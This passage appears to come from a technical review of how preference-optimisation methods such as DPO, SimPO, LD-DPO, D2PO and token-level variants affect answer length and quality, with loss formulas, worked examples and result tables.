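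Other recent work also treats averaging as a standard option. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines it with a learned scale that reflects how uncertain each comparison is. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), 447 of the 647 preference pairs teach a style, and their chosen responses are long analyses of roughly 190 to 226 words. The paper averages the log-ratios because, if they were summed, the model could win these pairs on length alone.

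A model can still learn to write more when the log-ratios are averaged. In the earlier example of a model that became less likely to stop after each sentence, the log-ratios were +0.065 for continuing and −0.223 for stopping. The average over these decisions is −0.223 for a one-sentence answer and +0.029 for an eight-sentence answer. The longer answer has the higher score, so training on labels that favour length can still make the model more likely to continue.

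Evidence on how normalisation affects quality is mixed. In Li and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, uniform weights with equal totals scored 4.5 points higher than DPO. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* found that adding normalisation to an attention-weighted version of DPO significantly lowered its scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that normalisation also reduces the effective $\beta$, so such a comparison tests two changes at once. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that adding a regularisation term to length-normalised DPO raised its length-controlled win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points on three models.

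### SimPO drops the reference model

SimPO also averages over tokens, but it uses log-probabilities instead of log-ratios. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out its loss. With $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ for the mean log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

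The target margin $\gamma$ is the lead that the chosen response needs before the sigmoid weight falls to 0.5. Dropping the reference model saves memory and makes the training reward match the likelihood the model uses to generate text.

Averaging is essential here because there is no reference model to cancel the effect of length on the summed log-probabilities. If every token in both responses has a log-probability of −0.5, the sums are −100 for 200 tokens and −50 for 100 tokens, so a loss based on sums would start with a large bias against the longer response. The averages are equal, so with $\gamma = 1$ the quantity inside the sigmoid is −1 whichever response is longer.

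Meng and colleagues conclude that SimPO performs well without exploiting length. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) reproduces their results for two instruction-tuned models. On Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.3% for DPO, 41.1% for R-DPO and 44.7% for SimPO. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 26.8%, 27.3% and 32.1%. SimPO's raw win rate on Mistral, 34.8%, was above its length-controlled rate, while DPO's, 24.9%, was below its own. This suggests that SimPO's answers on that model were longer than DPO's as well as better.

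SimPO can also fail completely. Shao and colleagues used it to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on the original UltraFeedback responses, which came from other models. The model's answers shrank to an average of 27 characters, and its raw win rate fell to 0.25%. Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo did not collapse on the same data, and Llama did not collapse when trained on its own responses. Shao and colleagues point out that the reference model gives more similar probabilities to two responses when the same model wrote both, so removing the reference model matters less in that case. The failure may therefore come from dropping the reference model rather than from averaging.

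### Sampling, cutting and decaying

The remaining weighting methods keep the reference model and DPO's sum. Let $T = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$ be the length of the shorter response.

SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, draws $T$ tokens at random from each response and applies DPO's margin to those tokens:

$$m_{\mathrm{SamPO}} = \beta\left(\sum_{t \in S_w} q^w_t - \sum_{t \in S_l} q^l_t\right), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = T$$

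The sets $S_w$ and $S_l$ contain the sampled positions. All tokens of the shorter response are kept, while each token of a response twice as long has a 50% chance of being sampled. Lu and colleagues also considered averaging the log-ratios and multiplying the means by the average length of the two responses to restore DPO's scale. They preferred sampling because averaging smooths out the variation among tokens. In expectation, though, SamPO's margin is the length-normalised margin multiplied by $T$, so sampling mainly adds noise.

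POET cuts instead of sampling. As *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) describes it, the method truncates the longer response to the length of the shorter one and then applies an ordinary loss such as DPO's:

$$m_{\mathrm{POET}} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(q^w_t - q^l_t\big)$$

The reasoning is that an early mistake affects everything the model writes afterwards, so training should emphasize the opening. Truncation could make a label wrong if the longer response was preferred because of the part that POET removes. The paper finds that differences in quality appear early and grow more slowly as the prefix gets longer, which makes wrong labels less likely. This pattern also fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the first 40% of each response gave DPO nearly all of its gain.

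LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps the excess tokens at a reduced weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $q_t = 0$ after a response has ended, the margin is

$$m_{\mathrm{LD}} = \beta\sum_{t \le T}\big(q^w_t - q^l_t\big) + \alpha\beta\sum_{t > T}\big(q^w_t - q^l_t\big)$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 gives DPO, and an $\alpha$ of 0 gives the same margin as POET.

D2PO, from Shao and colleagues, makes the weights decay with position at a rate $\gamma$ slightly below 1 (unrelated to SimPO's $\gamma$):

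$$m_{\text{D2PO}} = \beta\left(\sum_{t=0}^{|y_w|-1}\gamma^t q^w_t - \sum_{t=0}^{|y_l|-1}\gamma^t q^l_t\right)$$

With the usual $\gamma$ of 0.98, the weight halves about every 34 tokens and the total cannot exceed 50. The extra tokens in a long response therefore add little to the total.

The table applies each method to the running example, in which every token has a log-ratio of +0.02. It uses $\beta = 5$ for length-normalised DPO, 2 for SimPO and 0.1 for the others. The SimPO row assumes that both responses have the same average log-probability. The margin includes any length term or target margin.

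| Method | Total weight, 200 tokens | Total weight, 100 tokens | Margin if the longer is chosen | Margin if the shorter is chosen | Sigmoid weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 200 | 100 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.450, 0.550 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 200 | 100 | +1.2 | −1.2 | 0.231, 0.769 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SimPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.731, 0.731 |
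| SamPO | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| POET | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LD-DPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 150 | 100 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.475, 0.525 |
| D2PO, $\gamma = 0.98$ | 49.1 | 43.4 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.497, 0.503 |

SamPO and POET have identical rows, but SamPO includes the end token of the longer response half the time in this example, and POET never does.

### LD-DPO's answers

LD-DPO has the most consistent evidence of shorter answers. Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the average answer length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate in brackets.

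| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Base | 220 (6.6) | 266 (6.7) | 198 (7.6) | 259 (8.8) | 208 (10.4) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 (23.5) | 487 (25.5) | 461 (26.3) | 484 (26.1) | 449 (28.2) |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 167 (8.4) | 235 (12.6) | 155 (12.2) | 200 (14.6) | 144 (16.8) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 (38.3) | 393 (40.2) | 318 (41.1) | 368 (40.8) | 308 (44.0) |
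| Qwen2 7B Base | 173 (7.6) | 204 (10.2) | 168 (8.8) | 187 (10.9) | 155 (12.1) |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 (34.1) | 437 (35.6) | 365 (38.9) | 399 (37.1) | 356 (40.9) |

The paper says LD-DPO shortened answers by 10–40% relative to DPO, though its table shows reductions of 8% to 39%. In all six cases, LD-DPO's answers were also shorter than those of the model before preference training, so the method did more than cancel DPO's lengthening. R-DPO's average answer length was within 15 tokens of LD-DPO's on every model, but its win rate was 2 to 5 points lower. SamPO shortened answers only a little.

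Tuning may explain part of LD-DPO's lead. Liu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 and chose the best for each model, but listed a single setting for R-DPO. The best values for the instruction-tuned models were 0.3 for Llama 2, 0.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Qwen2. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, most of the shortening occurred as $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.5, and lower values reduced quality. The excess tokens evidently carry some useful information, which counts against discarding them entirely as POET does.

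In a further experiment on that model, Liu and colleagues reduced the excess weight only in longer chosen responses, only in longer rejected responses, or in both. Average length fell from DPO's 393 tokens to 352, 351 and 308, respectively. The first result fits the idea that DPO raises the probability of too many tokens in long chosen responses. The second is harder to explain, because when the rejected response is longer, DPO lowers the probability of more tokens than it raises, and weakening that push might be expected to lengthen answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that reducing the weight lets training focus on the shorter chosen response. Another possibility is that the model gets less training against the end token of the long response. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

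LD-DPO had little effect on answer quality on harder technical questions. On Arena-Hard, the same model's answers fell from 560 to 485 tokens, while its win rate was 28.0%, compared with 27.6% for DPO.

### D2PO's gains and lengths

Shao and colleagues report that when models train on their own responses, D2PO beats DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ by 5.9 to 8.8 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. DPO did better in their tests with $\beta = 0.01$.

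| Model | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6 (1,971) | 49.9 (1,937) | 53.5 (1,705) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.4 (1,737) | 57.1 (1,948) | 59.7 (1,950) |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 53.3 (2,081) | 57.3 (2,160) | 62.1 (1,853) |

D2PO gains 2.7 to 4.8 points over the better DPO runs. On Arena-Hard, it scores 2.1 points higher than those runs with Llama and 1.2 higher with Gemma, but 1.3 lower with Mistral.

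The smaller $\beta$ is the fairer comparison because decay lowers the effective $\beta$. In a 200-token response, the average weight is about a quarter. By default, D2PO counts positions from the start of the prompt, so a 50-token prompt multiplies every weight in the response by a further 0.36. A nominal $\beta$ of 0.1 then averages about 0.009 over the response. Counting from the prompt gave better results than counting from the response on all three models, but this may be due to the lower effective $\beta$ rather than the decay.

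The same issue affects a test that Shao and colleagues present as evidence that early tokens are important. They set $\gamma$ slightly above 1 to give later tokens more weight, and performance fell below DPO's. But with $\gamma = 1.02$, the weights in a 200-token response add up to more than 2,500, which raises the effective $\beta$ more than twelvefold. Of the six runs with this value, three ended with nearly the same win rates and answer lengths as before training, as expected with such a large $\beta$, and the other three collapsed during training. Because the test changes the total weight so much, it is weak evidence about which tokens matter.

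D2PO doesn't reliably shorten answers. When trained on their own responses, Llama and Mistral gave shorter answers with D2PO than with DPO, but Gemma gave longer ones. When trained on the original UltraFeedback responses, D2PO's answers were longer than DPO's on Llama (1,954 characters against 1,880) and Gemma (1,746 against 1,546), and slightly shorter on Mistral. Stronger decay made them longer still, averaging 1,929 to 2,113 characters at $\gamma = 0.95$. A likely reason is that decay leaves the end token with almost no weight. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the last token of a 200-token response has a weight of 0.018, so the loss barely teaches the model where to stop.

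The paper also reports that, on 1,000 random pairs, DPO's loss was larger when the chosen response was longer. Longer chosen responses therefore had smaller margins and larger sigmoid weights, which matches the earlier example for negative log-ratios. D2PO reduced the difference.

### Whether averaging teaches models to stop too early

Gupta and colleagues argue that averaging replaces one length problem with another. They observe that the average log-probability per token tends to be higher in longer responses, because later tokens are easier to predict. They call this the URSLA conjecture and support it with a plot of UltraFeedback responses under two base models. A loss such as SimPO's penalizes high averages for rejected responses, and shorter responses have lower averages. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model can reduce the loss by shortening poor responses, without learning what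 makes them poor.

The problem with this argument is that training can change the token probabilities of the rejected responses in a fixed dataset but cannot shorten those responses. Lowering the probabilities can make a model more likely to stop partway through a similar response, but DPO has the same effect, with more total weight on long rejected responses. The argument also applies less clearly to length-normalised DPO, which Gupta and colleagues include in their criticism, because its log-ratios subtract the reference model's trend with length. SimPO's collapse to 27 characters shows that a model can stop far too early, but does not establish that this is the cause.

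Their method, REFA, controls the end token directly. Its main loss extends SimPO to several responses per prompt, and with a single pair it is the same as SimPO's, with a target margin equal to the logarithm of one of REFA's settings. To this they add a penalty on stopping early. Write $e(y)$ for the probability of the end token at the point where response $y$ ends, and $L$ for the length of the longest response to the prompt. The penalty is

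$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{target}} = \lambda\sum_{y} e(y)\,\max(0,\, L - |y|)$$

In the running example, $L$ is 200, so the 200-token response has no penalty and the 100-token response has a penalty of $100\lambda\,e(y)$, even if the shorter response is the chosen one. The penalty therefore discourages good short answers as well as premature endings. Average length rose as Gupta and colleagues increased $\lambda$, and a moderate value of 0.00005 gave the best overall results.

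On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 49.7% with REFA and 44.7% with SimPO. The gap was smaller for Mistral 7B Instruct, at 32.5% and 32.1%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the end-token penalty, since REFA also trained on four responses per prompt and the SimPO figures came from earlier work. Over three rounds of training on its own responses, the Llama model's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.4% to 52.2% and its raw win rate from 38.7% to 60.3%. The growing difference suggests that its answers also became longer.

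The same approach can shorten answers. A second version of the penalty, $-\lambda\sum_y \log e(y)$, rewards the model for ending where the training responses end. Answers became shorter as $\lambda$ increased, and the length-controlled win rate peaked near $\lambda = 0.1$. A third version penalises the average end-token probability before a token budget $b$ and rewards it afterwards. Gupta and colleagues tried budgets of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens. As $\lambda$ grew, the average length approached the chosen budget, but strict enforcement lowered the win rate.

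## Whether token-level training shortens answers

A length penalty can shorten answers without identifying the tokens that made them better. Token-level training is supposed to shorten them through better credit assignment. The argument combines claims from several papers:

1. A few tokens decide why people prefer one response to another.
2. DPO gives every token the same weight, so it also makes the filler in chosen responses more likely.
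3. Token-level methods find the deciding tokens and give filler less weight.
4. A model trained this way writes less filler, so its answers are shorter.

Li and colleagues describe brevity as a "natural byproduct" of prioritizing essential content. Each step in this reasoning holds only in some cases, and the measured effects on length are mixed as well.

### Whether a few tokens decide a preference

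One wrong number can make a math solution incorrect, but the quality of an answer to an ordinary instruction is less likely to depend on a single token. In the token rewards Yang and colleagues obtained from GPT-4, roughly a third to a half of the tokens received 80% of the reward.

Li and colleagues examined a single answer, the one that names Paris as the capital of France and adds a short description. They replaced each token in turn with a padding token and measured the drop in the score from ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled their data. The score depended mainly on the plain statement that the capital is Paris, and the drops had a correlation of 0.76 with OTPO's weights. But a question with a one-word answer is the easiest case for this premise.

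Verbosity is much harder to trace to particular tokens. Suppose a reader prefers a 100-word answer to a 200-word answer that makes the same points. No word in the longer answer is wrong, and deleting any one of them would hardly change the reader's preference, so a search for a few decisive tokens could easily miss the problem. If any one token is responsible for the extra length, it is the first one after the point where the answer could have ended, and it may be as ordinary as "Additionally".

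### Whether DPO makes filler more likely

*TIS-DPO* objects that DPO adds noise to training by raising the reward of every token in the chosen response, including tokens that contributed little. This is true of a single pair, but much of the effect cancels over a whole dataset. If "I hope this helps" ends 40% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones, DPO raises the phrase's reward about as often as it lowers it. The reward rises overall only if the phrase is more common in chosen responses, in which case the labels favour it, or at least something that tends to accompany it.

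Tokens with equal weights can also receive gradients of different sizes, because the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. If the model gives "helps" a probability of 0.98 after "I hope this", the gradient is only 0.02 times the token's coefficient. If the first word of the phrase has a probability of 0.3, its gradient is 0.7 times the coefficient. DPO therefore affects filler mainly by changing the probability that the model begins it.

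*TIS-DPO* supports its objection with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the chance that a chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. The bound rises as token rewards vary more widely. If token rewards range over an interval of width 1 and the chosen response's expected average is 0.1 higher, the bound is 0.37 for two 100-token responses and 0.02 for two 400-token responses. The theorem concerns how reliable the labels are, and by that measure longer responses are less noisy. It does not directly address filler.

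### Whether the methods find the deciding tokens

Several methods called token-level do not identify which tokens decide the preference. TDPO gives every log-ratio a weight of 1, and TBPO applies the whole pair's preference label at every position. OTPO and TD-DPO do weight tokens differently, but OTPO gives more weight to what the two responses share, while TD-DPO emphasises what separates them.

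TIS-DPO has the best evidence, since its weights were high on the words that GPT-4 identified as making a response harmless. Zhao and colleagues describe sensible patterns in sample responses from Se-DPO. Variable names tended to get more credit than comment markers in code, character names got more in stories, and line breaks could get more in poems because they mark the structure. These are selected examples, and none tests whether the method recognises padding.

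A further problem is that TIS-DPO's strongest version, TGDPO and Se-DPO all treat a token as important if preference training has changed its probability. When DPO has learned to add filler, these methods can therefore give filler the weight meant for the deciding tokens. For example, if DPO has learned to favour a stock closing phrase, TGDPO gives that phrase more weight in chosen responses. Se-DPO would also tend to give it more weight, in both chosen and rejected responses.

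### Labels that reward length

If the labels favour long answers, accurate credit assignment makes the model more verbose. TIS-DPO's weights illustrate this in the earlier example, where slightly biased labels raise the probability of continuing after a sentence from 0.75 to 0.80. Training on the same labels swapped would lower it to about 0.70. The log-ratios between these two models give the following weights:

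| Decision after a sentence | Weight in a chosen response | Weight in a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14 | 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.88 |
| Stop | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 | 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.50 |

Compared with DPO, token-level training more strongly encourages continuing in chosen responses and discourages stopping in rejected ones. It more weakly encourages stopping in chosen responses and discourages continuing in rejected ones. All four changes favour longer answers, which accurately reflects what the labels reward.

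The average lengths of chosen and rejected responses do not always show such a preference. Li and colleagues built four datasets by sampling several responses from a model and having ArmoRM pick the best and worst. In all four, the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, both on average and at the median. DPO still lengthened answers in three of the four, by 14% in one of them. They attribute DPO's length bias to chosen responses being longer most of the time, which was not true of their own data. Rejected answers that were far too long could hide a preference for fuller answers among the rest, but the medians suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

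### Whether less weight on filler means less filler

Reducing a token's weight weakens DPO's effect on it, whether DPO is making the token more likely or less likely. Suppose a padded closing paragraph appears in 50 of every 100 chosen responses and 30 of every 100 rejected ones. DPO pushes the paragraph's probability up 50 times and down 30 times, a net upward push of 20. Halving the weight of its tokens reduces the net push to 10, so the model learns to pad less. But if the paragraph appears in 30 chosen and 50 rejected responses, DPO trains the model to leave it out, and halving the weight halves that effect too.

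If a filler paragraph had a weight of zero, the loss would not directly train the model to write it more or less often, so the model would write it about as often as the reference model does. Better credit assignment can therefore prevent DPO from adding padding, but ignoring filler does not train the model to remove padding it already wrote before DPO. If this were the only mechanism, answers should end up between their length before preference training and their length after standard DPO.

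A method that picks out meaningful words may give little weight to the end token, which occurs once per response. If the end token is down-weighted along with the filler, the model also learns less about where to stop.

### Measured lengths

The table gives average answer lengths, with a measure of quality in brackets. For Tulu 2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, the measure is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. For Pythia, it is the win rate against the SFT model on 256 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. The table includes R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO for comparison because they correct for length without estimating which tokens mattered.

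The Tulu 2 and Pythia results, and the Llama 3 8B results measured in tokens, come from Lu and colleagues. The results for TGDPO and Se-DPO come from Zhao and colleagues, and the rest from Li and colleagues. UF stands for UltraFeedback prompts and HS for HelpSteer2.

| Model and data | Before | DPO | Token-level method | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UF, tokens | 262 (9.99) | 372 (15.02) | TDPO: 290 (11.45) | 250 (13.40) | 339 (17.6) | – |
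| Llama 3 8B, UF, tokens | 421 (22.92) | 422 (23.20) | TDPO: 408 (24.57) | 377 (27.44) | 375 (32.01) | – |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH, tokens | – | 250 (74.5) | TDPO: 246 (52.5) | 246 (69.0) | 113 (82.8) | – |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR, tokens | – | 54 (61.0) | TDPO: 46 (47.8) | 47 (58.1) | 70 (65.7) | – |
| Llama 3 8B, UF, characters | 1,899 (22.92) | 2,168 (48.14) | OTPO: 1,791 (53.37) | – | 1,806 (52.17) | 2,036 (52.1) |
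| Llama 3 8B, HS, characters | 1,899 (22.92) | 1,945 (27.91) | OTPO: 1,991 (29.64) | 1,654 (28.23) | 1,991 (26.95) | 1,956 (28.55) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UF, characters | 2,041 (17.97) | 2,094 (26.02) | OTPO: 2,075 (26.97) | – | 2,084 (24.08) | 1,909 (26.56) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HS, characters | 2,041 (17.97) | 1,970 (19.99) | OTPO: 2,000 (20.5) | – | 2,018 (18.58) | 1,939 (20.29) |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HS, characters | 2,145 (16.82) | 2,100 (16.93) | OTPO: 2,074 (19.71) | – | 2,105 (18.26) | 2,107 (17.32) |
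| Mistral 7B, HS, characters | 1,630 (17.74) | 1,775 (27.25) | OTPO: 1,839 (30.35) | – | 1,844 (27.31) | 1,815 (28.22) |
| Llama 3 8B, UF, characters | – | 1,837 (38.2) | TGDPO: 1,882 (40.1) | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B, UF, characters | – | 1,837 (38.2) | Se-DPO: 2,215 (47.4) | – | – | – |

Li and colleagues describe their lengths as tokens, but the numbers are almost certainly character counts. They report a length of 1,899 and win rates of 22.57% and 22.92% for the untrained Llama 3 8B Instruct. Lu and colleagues report the same two win rates and a length of 421 tokens. If the 1,899 is in characters, that is about 4.5 characters per token.

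TDPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in all four comparisons, though only barely on HH. OTPO's were shorter in three comparisons and longer in three, and only one of the six differences exceeded 4%. Se-DPO's answers were 21% longer than DPO's, and TGDPO's were 2% longer. On Arena-Hard, they were 6% and 3% longer, respectively.

Nguyen and colleagues plotted TBPO's lengths without giving the numbers. On 200 HH prompts, both versions of TBPO wrote shorter answers than SFT, DPO, TDPO, TIS-DPO and BPO, and had the highest length-controlled win rates. TBPO-Q's answers were the shortest. On 200 summarisation prompts from TL;DR, a task not in TBPO's training data, its summaries were again shorter and won more often. The SFT model wrote the longest answers in both tests, so DPO had not made this model more verbose.

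ADPO, which compares two responses part by part, mostly lengthened mathematical answers. Token-level methods therefore do not generally shorten answers, and the cases where answers get shorter need an explanation.

### TDPO may simply have trained less

On Tulu 2, DPO added 110 tokens to the average answer and TDPO added 28, about 25% as many. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.0 points and TDPO raised it by 1.5, about 29% as much. TDPO looks like a weaker version of DPO, because its effects on length and quality were smaller by similar proportions.

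This is the expected result if TDPO's KL term keeps the model closer to the reference. Measuring the KL divergence after training would test this explanation directly. Comparing TDPO with a DPO model stopped when its answers reached 290 tokens would show whether TDPO does better than stopping DPO early. R-DPO had a better trade-off on the same model, giving shorter answers than before training while keeping about two-thirds of DPO's gain.

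TDPO's win rates against the SFT model it started from were 52.5% on HH and 47.8% on TL;DR. With 256 prompts, neither rate is distinguishable from 50%, so TDPO showed no clear improvement. Its TL;DR summaries were 8 tokens shorter than DPO's, but without the SFT model's average length, it is impossible to tell whether TDPO shortened the summaries or changed them less than DPO did.

The Llama result does not fit this pattern. TDPO's answers were 3% shorter than both DPO's and the starting model's, and its win rate was slightly higher. These differences are small, and DPO itself barely changed the model's answer length or win rate.

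### The limit on generated tokens

The HH lengths in the table are not a useful test of whether TDPO shortens answers, because Lu and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens. DPO's answers averaged 250 tokens and TDPO's averaged 246. If the answers that ended on their own averaged 100 tokens, then 96% of DPO's answers and 94% of TDPO's reached the limit. Without the limit, the two averages could have been far apart.

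TDPO and R-DPO also have the same reported average on HH, 246.28 tokens. This could happen if nearly all of both methods' answers reached the limit, but a match to two decimal places may instead be a copying error.

Pythia always generated its most probable next token in these tests, and small models often repeat themselves when they generate text this way. Many of the long answers may therefore have been loops, which would help explain why SamPO, at 113 tokens, had a higher win rate than DPO. The difference between 250 and 113 tokens may then reflect how often a model repeated itself rather than how much it padded its answers.

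### Equal total weight explains OTPO's shorter answers

OTPO chooses token weights and also gives both responses in a pair the same total weight. Li and colleagues tested these two changes separately in the one setting where OTPO shortened answers substantially. When each response's total weight equalled its length, the trained model's answers averaged 2,167 characters with optimal-transport weights and 2,168 with DPO. When both responses had the same total weight, answers averaged 1,791 characters with optimal-transport weights and 1,796 with uniform weights. The reduction therefore came from equalising the totals, and choosing tokens had practically no effect on length.

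The comparison with SamPO also gives no sign that OTPO's choice of tokens affects length. SamPO equalises the totals by dropping tokens at random, regardless of which ones matter, yet OTPO's average length was within 2% of SamPO's in all six settings, including those where both produced longer answers than DPO. OTPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in every setting, so its choice of tokens may improve quality.

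These results also rule out the simple mechanism described above, in which better credit assignment only keeps the model from learning to pad. On Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback prompts, OTPO's answers were 108 characters shorter than the model's answers before preference training. Ignoring filler should not make answers shorter than they were before training, and uniform weights with equal totals also made them shorter.

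Lu and colleagues also compared SamPO with two variants on Tulu 2. SamPO's answers averaged 339 tokens, with a length-controlled win rate of 17.6%. Averaging the log-ratios instead of sampling tokens reduced these to 283 tokens and 14.5%. SamPO-TopK, which apparently keeps the highest-ranked tokens instead of a random sample, produced answers averaging 341 tokens, with a win rate of 14.3%. If the name describes the method correctly, choosing tokens by rank rather than at random left length almost unchanged and lowered quality.

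Equal totals do not always shorten answers either. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were 70 tokens long, compared with 54 for DPO's, and SamPO's answers were slightly longer than DPO's on all four models trained with HelpSteer2 prompts. The effect evidently depends on the data, perhaps because DPO's unequal totals shorten answers on some datasets.

Se-DPO, which keeps DPO's unequal totals, made answers longer. Testing a version with equal totals would show how much of the extra length comes from that imbalance.

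### Truncation may explain TBPO's shorter answers

TBPO's loss stops at the end of the shorter response, so it cannot reinforce padding at the end of the longer one, even if the method does not detect that padding. Less training is unlikely to explain any shortening, because TBPO improved on the SFT model more than DPO did.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the brevity to better early decisions, and illustrate this with a school math problem. A serum makes a person grow an arm every 3 days and a leg every 5, and the task is to find how many limbs grow in 15 days. The baseline lists the arms after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 days, then does the same for the legs. TBPO's model divides 15 by 3 and by 5 and adds the results. Both get 8, but TBPO's solution is much shorter.

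The example shows how a good first step can shorten an answer without reducing filler. But it is a single selected case, and it does not separate the effect of comparing at every position from the effect of the cut-off. Applying DPO's single comparison to responses cut to the same length, and dividing by that length, could separate them. If this produced answers as short as TBPO's, the token-level comparison would not be needed to explain their length.

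### Settings can matter as much as the method

Lu and colleagues trained SamPO on Llama 3 8B for one pass through the data with five values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Average tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 317 | 33.12 |
| 0.05 | 396 | 29.99 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 29.06 |
| 0.3 | 422 | 28.46 |
| 0.5 | 424 | 26.71 |

Changing $\beta$ alone shifted the average answer length by more than 100 tokens, far more than the difference between TDPO and DPO on the same model. With a large $\beta$, answers stayed at about the starting length of 421 tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, they averaged 420 tokens after one pass and 375 after three. SamPO's answers therefore got shorter as the model moved further from the reference model, whereas DPO's answers on Tulu 2 kept getting longer over three passes. Keeping a model close to its starting point can make its answers look either concise or verbose,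 depending on whether further training would have lengthened or shortened them.

The main comparison used the same $\beta$ for DPO, TDPO and SamPO on each model, and a single value of TDPO's $\alpha$. Sharing $\beta$ does not hold the strength of training constant, because the methods give tokens different total weights or add KL terms. Nguyen and colleagues likewise used published settings for TDPO and TIS-DPO instead of tuning them for their own data. Li and colleagues chose $\beta$ by testing DPO and then used the same value for OTPO, which if anything favours DPO.

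The length of DPO's answers varies from one paper to another. Li et al. and Zhao et al. both trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on five of its own responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked by ArmoRM. DPO's answers averaged 2,168 characters in the first paper and 1,837 in the second. The 331-character gap is nearly as large as OTPO's reduction of 377 or Se-DPO's increase of 378. Lengths are therefore comparable only within a paper, and even there a single run is weak evidence.

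### Longer answers are not always padded

Judges that prefer longer answers could overrate Se-DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, its raw win rate was 9.8 points above DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was 9.2 points above. Controlling for length removes very little of the lead, which supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that verbosity alone does not explain the gain. But the length-controlled win rate does not measure whether the extra 378 characters contained anything useful.

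Correcting for length reverses the ranking of OTPO and DPO on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback prompts. DPO had the higher raw win rate, 51.5% to 47.6%, but OTPO had the higher length-controlled win rate. Whether OTPO's shorter answers are an improvement here depends on how much of the judge's preference for DPO one attributes to length.

The HH results show that answers can also become too short. SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens and beat the SFT model's 79% of the time. Where the preferred response in the dataset was "I'll give you the links", SimPO's model wrote only "Sure!". Lu and colleagues consider such answers too simple to be informative, although GPT-4 often preferred them. Average length can fall because a model pads less or because it has stopped answering the question, and win rates do not always distinguish the two.

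The comparisons in the table measure length and judged quality, so any conclusion about padding is an inference from the two. Measuring verbosity directly would require identifying the sentences a reader could delete without losing anything, which none of the comparisons does.

### Reasoning models offer a way to locate surplus text

In mathematics, a program can sometimes identify where further writing did harm. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write a long chain of reasoning before giving a final answer. These models often state an answer partway through, for example by writing "the answer is 12", and then reconsider it. Because the correct answer is known, a program can check each stated answer. If the model had the right answer and then abandoned it, the later reasoning did harm.

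DASH builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. DASH splits each attempt into segments at its intermediate answers and gives each segment its own credit.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer at token 400 but switches to a wrong one at token 700. If GRPO assigns the attempt a credit of −1, all 700 tokens receive it. With the default settings and the same overall credit, DASH gives the first 400 tokens a small positive credit of 0.1. The remaining 300 get a negative credit that falls from −1 to −3 as the model continues. If the model had instead switched from a wrong answer to the right one, those 300 tokens would have received positive credit.

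Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and tested it on four sets of competition-level and other hard problems. DR-GRPO in the table is a version of GRPO that removes a length bias from the loss. The brevity bonus rewards shorter correct attempts regardless of their content.

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.65 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
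| GRPO | 56.95 | 61.8 | 45.4 |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 56.88 | 58.5 | 45.9 |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.48 | 62.1 | 47.2 |
| DR-GRPO | 58.13 | 62.2 | 50.3 |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 59.45 | 65.3 | 47.5 |

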